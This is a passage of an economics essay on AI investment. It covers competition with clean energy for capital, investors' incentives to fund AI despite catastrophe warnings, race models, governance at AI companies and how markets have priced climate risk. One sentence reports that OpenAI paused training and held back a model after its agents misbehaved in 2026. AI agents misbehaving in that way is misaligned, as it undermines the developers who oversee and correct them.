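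Data centres and clean power plants compete for substations, transformers and electricians. Heatmap's *AI’s Stumbles Are Tripping Up Energy Stocks* cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle, a large data centre operator, had delayed some projects from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Wind and solar developers presumably face some of the same shortages. But shortages alone don't show that AI took a grid connection or an electrician from a wind farm. That would require data on who got connected and who was hired.

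Equipment prices offer a rough check on AI's effect. Lazard finds that grid batteries became more expensive in the United States this year, and it blames tariffs that cut off cheap Chinese cells. Worldwide, the installed cost of a large four-hour battery fell by almost 30% in 2025. The periods differ slightly, but if AI demand were the main cause of the US increase, prices should have risen in other countries too, so tariffs look like the better explanation. The cause is less clear for transformers, since AI and the wider expansion of grids both add to demand.

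### AI companies as customers for clean power

The Unit 1 reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania closed in 2019 because it could not compete on price. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years, and its owner is now preparing to restart it. Lazard puts the cost of power from restarted American reactors at around $71 per megawatt-hour, about a third of its average for new ones. Rozmaryn sees the deal as a sign of a wider change in which AI companies compete with clean energy for capital but also buy the power it produces.

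The same demand helps newer technologies. Fervo Energy, which drills for geothermal heat, raised about $2 billion when it listed its shares in May 2026 and later signed a new deal to sell power to Google. X-Energy, a nuclear company, raised $1 billion in its own listing. Such companies need early customers who will pay a premium for reliable power. If geothermal costs then fall even part of the way that solar costs did, the benefits will reach far beyond data centres. This is the best argument that AI helps climate mitigation, but most of the gain depends on cost reductions that haven't happened yet.

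The harm from new gas plants is easier to predict. ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* reports that BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of American data centres' power demand in 2035 by 83% since December, to 194 gigawatts. Lazard attributes a sharp rise in announced gas plants to growing demand, even though power from new gas plants costs more than at any time in 15 years. A data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. If new gas plants supply half of that, they emit roughly 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and they may run for decades.

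Google reported that its emissions were about 50% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft reported an increase of more than a fifth since 2020. These totals already credit the companies for the clean power they buy. Buying power from a wind farm that would have run anyway lowers a company's reported emissions without lowering the world's. Deals that restart a closed reactor or build a new geothermal plant deserve more credit because they add clean power.

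The fall in AI shares in late 2026 gives an early hint that investors don't see AI as mainly taking capital from clean energy. If they did, clean energy companies should gain when AI shares fall. On 5 November, Nvidia fell by 9%, and two power companies fell with it, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, wind turbines and grid equipment, lost about 6%, and Constellation Energy, which is preparing to restart Three Mile Island, lost 3%. Heatmap describes a similar episode in December 2025, when Constellation fell by more than 6%, and the solar companies also fell, First Solar by more than 5% and Canadian Solar by almost 9%.

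One-day moves are weak evidence, since frightened investors often sell many kinds of shares at once. But on 5 November investors worried that Democrats' midterm victories would slow the building of data centres, which would directly reduce demand for power. Worland (2026), in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom*, expects a pullback to reduce pressure to build fossil fuel plants but also leave new clean technologies with fewer customers. A long slump might also lower interest rates by reducing AI borrowing, which would help wind and solar. Private funding reacts more slowly than share prices, so any effect on clean energy start-ups would show up later.

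### Has attention moved from climate to AI?

Investors pay less attention to climate than they did five years ago, but the decline began before the AI boom. Executives of large American companies mentioned environmental, social and governance issues on earnings calls most often around the end of 2021. Flows into sustainable funds and average shareholder support for environmental proposals also peaked in 2021. Mentions of AI took off only in 2023. A comparison that starts in 2023 shows attention to AI rising as attention to climate falls, but leaves out the earlier part of the climate decline.

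Things other than attention also affect these measures. American regulators made it easier in 2025 for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, so a drop in proposals may be weak evidence of what shareholders want. Surveys of institutional investors would need to make them choose between AI and climate, because an investor asked about each separately can call both important. AI dominated discussions at New York Climate Week in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Much of that discussion was about emissions from data centres, so it was also attention to climate.

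Politics explains the retreat of finance's climate alliances better than AI does. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The largest American banks left in the weeks around Trump's return to office in January 2025, and the alliance closed that October. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms, suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left, and later resumed with a looser pledge. Republican officials had accused such groups of breaking competition law, and Texas had sued BlackRock and two other asset managers. The end of the banking alliance may have changed little, since the IEA found that its former members' financing of renewable projects grew about as fast as other banks' did.

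Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in climate technology, published a climate memo the same October. He argued that climate change is serious but will not end civilisation, and that funders should judge their spending by how much it improves people's lives, especially in the poorest countries. Some climate scientists replied that this was a false choice between limiting warming and improving lives, because warming damages the health and harvests that Gates wants to protect. Trump claimed the memo as a victory, and Gates said Trump had misread it.

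In the memo, Gates described a trade-off between cutting emissions and spending on things like vaccines and farming, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that technology leaders have moved on from climate to AI. Aid budgets were shrinking at the time, so more money for one cause could easily mean less for another. Investors in AI and clean energy are less constrained, because companies can borrow more when they expect high returns.

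## Why do investors fund rapid AI growth when its makers warn of catastrophe?

Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. Investors still paid $81.3 billion for its shares in November 2026. They could believe the warning and still buy, because someone who buys $10,000 of shares may gain or lose thousands of dollars but barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who refuses to buy is just as exposed to the danger and misses any profit if the catastrophe never happens.

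Venture funds, suppliers and the AI companies themselves are large enough to affect how fast AI advances, but they have other reasons to keep spending.

### A bet that pays investors and costs everyone else more

Suppose a $100 stake in an AI company has a 10% chance of returning $2,000 and otherwise returns nothing. The company also has a 5% chance of doing $10,000 of damage to people who have no part in the deal. The investor's average return is $200, a gain of $100 after subtracting the stake. The average loss to other people is $500. On average, the investment therefore leaves society as a whole $400 worse off, even though it doubles the investor's money.

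Even if the law made the company liable for all the damage, victims could collect only what the company has, because shareholders' losses are capped. Investors would therefore not face the full expected cost of $500, a cost that would deter any of them. If damage is equally likely whether or not the company succeeds, the company will usually be worthless when damage occurs, and it will pay only $10 on average. If only successful companies cause damage, because the most capable systems are the most dangerous, the company can always pay $2,000. Its average payment is then $100, which wipes out the investor's expected gain, though victims still recover only a fifth of their losses. Compulsory insurance for the full $10,000 would make the investor face the whole expected cost, if an insurer would sell it.

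Regulation can take effect before the damage happens, so it doesn't depend on what the company can pay afterwards. Suppose safety tests cost $50 and cut the chance of damage from 5% to 0.25%. Expected damage falls to $25 and the investor still expects to make $50, which leaves society with an expected net gain of $25. No investor would pay for the tests voluntarily, because they halve the expected profit. But the regulator has to know that the tests work and apply the rule to rivals in other countries too.

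Diversified ownership could give investors a financial reason to object. If a project had an expected profit of $100 and expected damage of $500, a pension fund that owned 10% of the company and 10% of everything the damage might hit would expect to gain $10 and lose $50, so it would want the project stopped. But if only a fifth of the damage fell on things the fund owned, its expected loss would equal its $10 gain, and it would have no financial reason to object. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would probably fall outside any portfolio, since investors don't own shares in other people's lives. Diversified funds also gain when the other companies they own use AI well, so they may want faster progress than the AI developers' own shareholders do.

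The example leaves out such benefits. If success were worth $4,000 to customers beyond what they paid, society would break even. That is plausible if producers keep only about 2% of the returns from new technology, as Nordhaus estimated. Whether this is a good bet for the world depends on how large the benefits are and how likely the damage is.

### Fund managers, index funds and suppliers

Venture fund managers typically keep about 20% of the profits while bearing little of the losses. The fund's clients should prefer a $100 investment that returns $150 for certain to one with a 10% chance of returning $1,400, or $140 on average. But the manager's share of the profit is $10 on the first and, on average, $26 on the second. In practice, managers usually take a share of the whole fund's profit, so losses offset gains, and a manager who loses clients' money will struggle to raise another fund.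 This weakens the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it, because one enormous success can pay for dozens of failures. Venture funds therefore look for markets where they expect few winners, since only a dominant company is likely to return many times the original investment.

A venture fund has to sell its holdings within about ten years. When a company lists its shares, early investors can pass the remaining risk to new shareholders. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns that large listings may move "unquantified risk" to less informed buyers, including small savers, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The ECB expects American listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025.

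Managers who buy listed shares have a different problem, because clients judge them against an index. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the index and a cautious manager owns none of them. In a year when AI shares rise 40% and the rest rise 5%, the index gains 15.5% and the manager gains 5%. After three such years, many clients will have left, perhaps just before the crash that would have proved the manager right. Holding AI shares in the same proportion as the index is safer for a manager's career, even if the manager thinks they are overpriced. Funds that track an index have no choice. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* cites an estimate from the analytics firm Intropic that, by the end of the year, such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

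Suppliers have the most direct reason to want fast growth. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If a chipmaker buys a $10 billion stake in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, and 70 cents of each dollar of sales is gross profit, the chipmaker gets $7 billion back at once, so the stake costs it $3 billion. The deal is less attractive if the AI company would have bought the chips anyway with other investors' money.

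These circular deals make it hard to tell how much demand for AI comes from paying customers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, counted over $100 billion in stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. 潇湘 (2026) reports in *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* that the ECB thinks the deals inflate the revenue both sides expect. A chipmaker's rising sales may then attract new investors to AI, even though the chipmaker supplied some of the money for those sales. Croucher reports that Nvidia, which has also backed its customers' data centre loans, now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

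### Why companies race even when they would rather not

An AI company that fears catastrophe may still press ahead because it expects a rival to do so. Suppose two companies could each build a very powerful AI. The winner gets a prize worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and each company's owners and staff lose 200 if there is one. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a catastrophe is as likely as if only one raced. The table shows what each company can expect.

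| Chance of catastrophe | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10 | −25 | −60 | 0 |
| 40% | −20 | −50 | −80 | 0 |

At a 30% risk, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. At 40%, racing makes sense only if the rival races too. Two companies that trusted each other could both stop, and neither would gain by cheating. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to keep when company leaders think the danger is very high, while one made when they think it is serious but lower needs penalties.

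Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, each company divides its resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of arriving first. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Giving every company more money always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous only on one side of the critical market size.

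Governments may race for the same reason. In standard investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. But Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while admitting that it could end in catastrophe. In his model, the fear that a rival will move first outweighs the value of waiting. He predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the winner still takes everything. OpenAI's decisions to pause training and hold back a model after its agents misbehaved in 2026 are fairly weak evidence against this prediction, since one company's pause doesn't end a race.

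### How much danger is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set out what a society should do if it could decide for everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises growth in consumption per person to a rate g, such as 10% a year, but brings a yearly hazard rate h of human extinction. If society uses the AI for T years, consumption rises by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). Using it for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

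h × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. v(c) combines them into the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v(c) at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. At a hazard rate of 1%, the expected loss from another year is 6% of a year's consumption, below the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should not start. The break-even hazard rate is about 1.7%.

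If society does start, it should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable compared with consumption as people get richer. When to stop depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, measured by η in Ramsey's formula, which Jones calls γ. At a hazard rate of 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and v rises slowly. It reaches 10 after 40 years of rapid growth, when consumption is 55 times higher, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. If η is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If η is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

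The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when η is above 1, however much a person consumes. In Jones's calibration, Americans are already most of the way to that ceiling, so more consumption could add only modestly to their wellbeing, while extinction would eliminate it.

In a second model, society faces the entire risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk society should accept if the alternative is to continue with 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years.

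| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| η just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, medical cures are the best reason to accept a large risk, because the value of longer lives doesn't run into the ceiling. A person who escapes death from cancer gains years of life, which extinction would take away. After Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times.

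Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if the only benefit is unlimited consumption, but raises it if lives also double in length. With η at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and rises from 30% to 91% in the second, because so many future people would benefit. I would not put much trust in a 91% cut-off.

Jones's argument depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, an assumption he grants many people reject. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, and he describes his hazard rates as "completely made up".

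Jones's model implies that the rich should be the most cautious, because extra consumption matters least to them, yet rich people and large institutions supply most of the funding for AI. These funders may think the danger is far below Jones's cut-offs, or hope that AI will lengthen their lives. They may also believe that AI will arrive whether or not they fund it, in which case Jones's question about what society should do has little bearing on their choice.

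### What the spending implies about growth

Capital spending offers a rough measure of the benefits that company managers expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer these expectations from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They assume that managers invest until the last dollar just breaks even. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment lasts about four years, they have to replace a quarter of it each year, so spending $155 billion a year could maintain a stock worth $620 billion.

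In the model, the best size for this stock rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies must expand the stock to m times its old size and then replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. Wachter and Wachter put the companies' total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which gives

620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75 × m) = 2,452,

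so m is about 2.7. The spending pays off only if AI productivity rises by about that much. On their assumptions, the enlarged stock must earn about 40% of its value each year, made up of a 15% return and 25% for replacement. That comes to roughly $670 billion a year after other costs.

A single jump of this size would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for a 50% chance of another equal jump in each of 2029 and 2030. One more would raise the total gain to about 20%, and two more to 58%. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the higher figures have much weaker support than the 5%. Even 5% is far above the estimate by economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they cite, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

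Managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that companies in a winner-takes-all market may each build for a share that not all of them can win. Their analysis also relies on a spending estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has issued a formal forecast for that year. The spending adds less to growth than its size suggests because much of the hardware is imported, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) show.

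Capital spending is even weaker evidence about the danger. A manager who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe would build much the same data centres as one who saw none if the damage fell on other people. Wachter and Wachter's model doesn't include an AI catastrophe.

### Borrowing makes delay more expensive

Most American hyperscalers now spend more on AI than their operations bring in. They have issued over $200 billion of bonds in the United States this year, according to Realtid. The Federal Reserve estimates debt financing for advanced computing at about $680 billion in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Festen slut enligt ECB*.

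Much of the borrowing does not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. A company signs a long lease on a data centre that a developer has yet to build, and the developer borrows the construction money against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the technology company records the lease only when the building is ready to use. Promises to buy chips and cloud computing similarly stay off the balance sheet. The ECB counted $4.5 trillion of such commitments at eight companies, almost four times its figure for 2025, according to Protos. The Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion at seven of them. Some of these promises may overlap, since Anthropic's promise to rent computing from Amazon may lead Amazon to promise to buy chips for the same data centre. The overlap would make the total less alarming, but trouble at one company could then quickly reach the others.

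In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, the ECB says that current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. It compares the rapid move into debt with the dotcom and subprime bubbles but does not call AI a bubble. The debts last longer than many of the chips. A company that repays a ten-year loan in equal parts still owes 60% after four years, when its chips may need replacing. The ECB also warns that lenders could lose money even if AI transforms the economy, as Croucher notes. Similarly, after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, demand eventually caught up with the networks, but many of the companies that built them went bankrupt. Euro area banks have little direct exposure. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* puts their commitments to 165 companies in the AI supply chain at €24.3 billion.

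Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times. Its listing and private share sale raised over $107 billion. As an illustration, if it paid for the computing evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, and the new money would last about 14 months. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 but reached only about $4.6 billion, with an operating loss of $8 billion. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing very quickly, even if some contracts let it postpone or resell part of the computing.

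These fixed costs make a slowdown expensive. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, a $10 billion AI data centre costs $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, regardless of use. A company that pauses training loses less than the full amount because it can still use its chips to serve customers with existing models. It loses more if customers leave for a rival that kept training.

### What could make a company slow down?

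In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX echoed the call, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company in the 30% row of the race table would want this, because stopping alone would leave it worse off but stopping together would benefit everyone. The call is therefore consistent with both sincere fear and continued racing until an agreement exists.

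At the listing, Amodei went further, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. He argued that the listing made this easier by strengthening the company's finances. He is partly right, because Anthropic never has to repay money it raised by selling shares. But he also told CNBC that the company hopes to borrow in future, and lenders will expect payment during a pause. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, their stake would lose nearly $30 billion in value. They would still be extremely rich, so the fear of losing staff, customers and influence to rivals may matter more to them than the money.

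Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who choose to slow down, but it doesn't force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

In 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain the power, over time, to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could in principle replace a board that rushed a dangerous model. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore probably resist a few investors who want faster development better than it can resist nearly all of them.

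The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had this kind of control when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not use it without destroying the company. In a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's charitable budget now depends heavily on OpenAI's value, which gives it a financial reason to want growth as well. OpenAI has nonetheless shown some restraint, as Altman has signalled that it will delay its own listing because of safety risks.

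Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta despite owning a much smaller share of its stock, so he could slow its AI work without fear of a shareholder revolt, and shareholders who wanted him to slow down could not make him do so.

Large index fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, can't easily sell their AI shares, but they can vote, and they could press every AI company to slow down at once so that no single company falls behind. But they also own shares in the chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from rapid AI growth, and a joint campaign to slow AI could bring lawsuits like the one Texas filed over climate alliances.

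## How well have markets priced climate change, wars and pandemics?

Investors who buy shares in a dangerous industry may still pay less for them because of the danger. AI shares have too short a history to show much about this, but researchers can study decades of prices affected by climate change, wars and pandemics. Climate change is the best-studied case because the damage differs from place to place. Researchers can compare two houses on the same stretch of coast and see whether buyers pay less for the one that will flood sooner.

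Economists divide climate risk into physical risk, which is the chance of damage from heat, storms and rising seas, and transition risk, which is the chance that laws, carbon taxes or cheaper clean technology will make polluting businesses less profitable. There is much better evidence that prices reflect physical risk than that they reflect transition risk.

### What very long leases reveal

Most flats in England are leaseholds. The buyer owns the flat for a fixed term, often 99 or 999 years when the lease begins, and then it returns to the freeholder, whose ownership has no end date. The price gap between a leasehold and an identical freehold is therefore what buyers pay today to own the property after the lease ends. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, measured this gap in Britain and Singapore.

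In the simplest model, a lease of T years sells below the freehold by a fraction

e^(−(r − g) × T),

where r is the yearly return on housing and g is the growth of rents. With a return of 6.5% and rent growth of 2%, a 100-year lease should be only about 1% cheaper. Giglio and colleagues found that it was 10–15% cheaper. Leases of 125 to 150 years sold for 5–8% less than freeholds, and leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price. Tenants paid the same rent whatever the length of the lease, so the cheaper flats were probably no worse to live in. Buyers seem to have discounted rents more than a century away at under 2.6% a year, although housing as a whole earned much more than that. This fits Weitzman's argument that the discount rate should fall with distance, and it is closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%.

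A newer study casts some doubt on the size of the effect. Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025), in *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, used more than 130,000 British lease extensions between 2000 and 2024. They compared each extended flat with similar flats whose leases stayed the same, so hidden differences in quality mostly cancel out. From the jump in price they estimated the long-run housing yield, the ratio of rent to price that buyers expect in the distant future. It was about 5.2% until 2006 and fell to 2.7% by 2024. At 5.2%, a 100-year lease should sell for only about 0.6% less than a freehold, and at 2.7% for about 7% less. The two studies disagree about the mid-2000s, and the newer one has the stronger design because it follows the same flat over time.

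Rental yields on British property are higher in areas with more risk of flooding and subsidence, so buyers there pay less for each pound of rent. This suggests that buyers consider climate risk, and that the distant future affects property prices.

### Houses that will flood

Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2017), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, studied over 460,000 sales of American homes within a quarter of a mile of the coast between 2007 and 2016. They compared homes that would flood if the sea rose six feet with homes that would not. The homes in each comparison had the same number of bedrooms, sold in the same month and postcode, and were at nearly the same elevation and distance from the sea. The exposed homes sold for 6.6% less on average, and the discount was larger for homes that would flood sooner.

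| Sea-level rise that floods the home | Discount | Years until flooding that the discount implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% | 78 |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% | 80 |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% | 101 |
| 6 feet | 4.4% | 122 |

The last column assumes that a flooded home is worth nothing and that buyers use the low discount rate from the lease study. At about 2.5%, losing a $500,000 house in 122 years costs the buyer about $25,000 today, or 5% of the price. At 7%, it costs about $130. If American buyers instead used the 5% or so that Bäcker-Peral and colleagues find for Britain before the financial crisis, the same price discounts would imply flooding in roughly 40 to 60 years. Either buyers would then be more pessimistic than most scientists, or something other than expected flooding would explain part of the discount. The second explanation seems less likely because Bernstein and colleagues found that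 exposed homes rented for as much as others. Tenants should have paid less if the homes were shabbier or already flooded often.

The discount came almost entirely from people buying second homes or properties to let. They paid about 10% less for exposed homes, and their discount rose from 8.7% to 14.8% after 2014, when new reports had raised forecasts of sea-level rise. People who planned to live in the home paid about the same whether it was exposed or not, except in places where residents worried a lot about climate change. Bernstein and colleagues interpret this as a difference in sophistication between the two groups of buyers. A few optimists can also set the price, because a house goes to the highest bidder. In a busy market, a buyer who ignores sea-level rise will usually outbid one who doesn't, and the discount did largely disappear in the busiest markets.

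Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. Land is sinking in some coastal areas and rising in others, so two houses at the same height and distance from the sea can flood decades apart. Murfin and Spiegel compared such houses and found almost no difference in price. Their estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

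This design avoids a problem in the other study, where the exposed homes are also slightly lower and may differ in ways the data don't capture. But for prices to reflect the risk it measures, buyers would need to know that the land under one town sinks faster than the land under another. A buyer could look at a flood map, pay less for a low-lying house and still know nothing about sinking land. The two results are compatible if buyers respond only to the exposure they can easily see.

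Prices may also adjust slowly. *Neglected No More* (Keys and Mulder, 2022) found that in coastal Florida, home sales in the communities most exposed to rising seas fell by 20% between 2013 and 2016 relative to less exposed ones, while prices kept rising at the same pace in both. It took until 2019 for prices in the exposed areas to fall by 5% relative to the others. Sellers kept asking for high prices, and unsold homes piled up. Owners may wait years before accepting less than they paid, so a study of prices alone would miss that people were already buying fewer homes there.

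Insurance can lower house prices in risky areas even when buyers ignore the risk. Mortgage lenders usually require insurance, so a higher premium reduces what an owner gains from the house each year, just as a lower rent would. If the premium rises permanently by $1,000 a year, the house's value should fall by about $20,000 at a yield of 5%, and by about $37,000 at 2.7%. In later work, Keys and Mulder found that the average American premium rose by about a third between 2020 and 2023. In 2025 they estimated that the insurance shock since 2018 had lowered prices by about $44,000 in the postcodes most exposed to hurricanes and wildfires. But insurers reset premiums every year, so the risk of a flood in 2080 affects today's house price through insurance only if buyers anticipate future premiums.

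### Bonds and weather futures

Professional investors trade bonds issued by American school districts, which repay their debts mostly from local property taxes. If rising seas destroy homes, a district will have less to tax. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields*, compared districts in the same county and period to keep county-wide economic troubles from distorting the result. They found no clear effect of exposure to sea-level rise on interest rates before 2013. By 2015, a district with about ten percentage points more of its homes exposed to six feet of sea-level rise paid an extra 0.053 percentage points of interest, or $5,300 a year on a $10 million loan.

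The effect is small but fairly well established, plausibly between 2.7 and 7.9 basis points. It was larger for bonds with longer maturities, as expected for a risk that grows over time. Using a model of default risk, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that a premium of this size is consistent with a 2.4–5.6% fall in the value of the income behind the bonds, or a small rise in the uncertainty of that income. Investors did not seem to expect mass defaults.

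Uncertainty seems to matter more than the central forecast. The premium followed the spread of sea-level projections more closely than their midpoint, because a lender gets the same interest if the sea rises less than expected but may lose money if it rises much more. In 2007, the UN's climate panel expected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and some later studies put the upper limit at 2.5 metres. Bond prices reacted within a few years of this shift, though the science had been developing since the 1980s.

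An earlier study by Marcus Painter found that flood risk raised long-term municipal bond yields by 23.4 basis points, starting in 2007. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues repeated his analysis, the effect peaked in 2009 and faded after the recession. Cities exposed to floods may have suffered more in the financial crisis, so the higher yields may not have reflected flood risk.

The cleanest evidence comes from weather futures. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders can buy a future tied to a city's cooling degree days, which count how far each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, so a day averaging 85°F adds 20. Each degree day is worth $20, so a trader who buys a July future at 300 earns $600 if the month ends at 330. *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019) examines these futures in eight American cities from 2001 to 2020, using prices from about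 four weeks before each month began. Weather forecasts are useless that far ahead, so the price can reflect only the expected climate.

Prices for each summer month rose by about 2.4 degree days a year, in line with climate models and not significantly different from the observed trend of about 3. Winter contracts fell as less heating was needed, except for February in the north-eastern cities, which traders came to expect to be colder. Schlenker and Taylor connect this exception to research on shifts in the winds around the Arctic, which the older climate models did not include. The change in prices began around the winter of 2007–08, just after a key publication. Traders seem to have followed the science more closely than recent temperatures.

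These futures show that markets can incorporate climate research, but over a horizon of only a few weeks. A trader who bets against the warming trend soon loses money, while someone who overpays for a beach house may not live to see the flood that would show the price was wrong.

### Do investors charge polluters more?

If investors fear climate policy, they should demand a higher return for holding the shares of heavy emitters. *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2019) found such a carbon premium in American shares from 2005 to 2017. Companies whose direct emissions were one standard deviation above average earned an extra 1.8% a year. The equivalent premium was 2.9% for emissions from the electricity a company buys and 4.0% for those from its suppliers and other indirect sources. There was no premium in the 1990s, when few investors thought about carbon.

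A premium of this size would make it more expensive for polluters to raise money for projects such as new refineries. If a share pays $5 a year forever, investors who want an 8% return will pay $62.50 for it, but investors who want 9.8% will pay only about $51, almost a fifth less.

The premium depends on a company's total emissions and disappears when researchers use emission intensity, or emissions per dollar of sales, instead. Yet a carbon tax of $50 a tonne would do far more damage to a company that emits a kilogram per dollar of sales than to one that emits a gram, however large the second company is. Bolton and Kacperczyk admit that their result is surprising, but argue that regulators go after the largest emitters and that big plants are the easiest for clean technology to replace. They also found that funds tend to avoid companies with high direct emission intensity, especially in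 oil, power and cars, but that intensity has no effect on returns. Boycotts by ethical investors therefore can't easily explain the premium.

Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Are carbon emissions associated with stock returns?*, think the premium comes from the data. Many companies don't report emissions, so data vendors estimate them, and the estimates are closely related to a company's financial results. According to the researchers' summary for PRI, a responsible investment network, returns in a sample of 2,729 American firms were linked to estimated emissions but not to the emissions that companies disclosed. Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that total emissions are the right measure of transition risk, and the two sides still disagree.

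Shaojun Zhang argues in *Carbon Returns across the Globe* that timing can distort the measured link between emissions and stock returns. A company's emissions rise when it sells more, but the figures are published many months later. If a steelmaker has an excellent 2015, its emissions and share price both rise that year, but nobody could have used the 2015 emissions figure to buy the shares in January. Matching the two would make high emissions appear to go with high returns, even though strong sales raised both. After Zhang accounted for the delay, American companies with higher emission intensity had lower returns than others in recent years, and the results abroad were mixed.

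Another objection is that all these studies use past returns to measure what investors expected, as *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?* (2024) stresses. If polluting companies turned out more profitable than investors had expected, their shareholders earned higher returns without having demanded them. The paper finds that this explains part of the premium.

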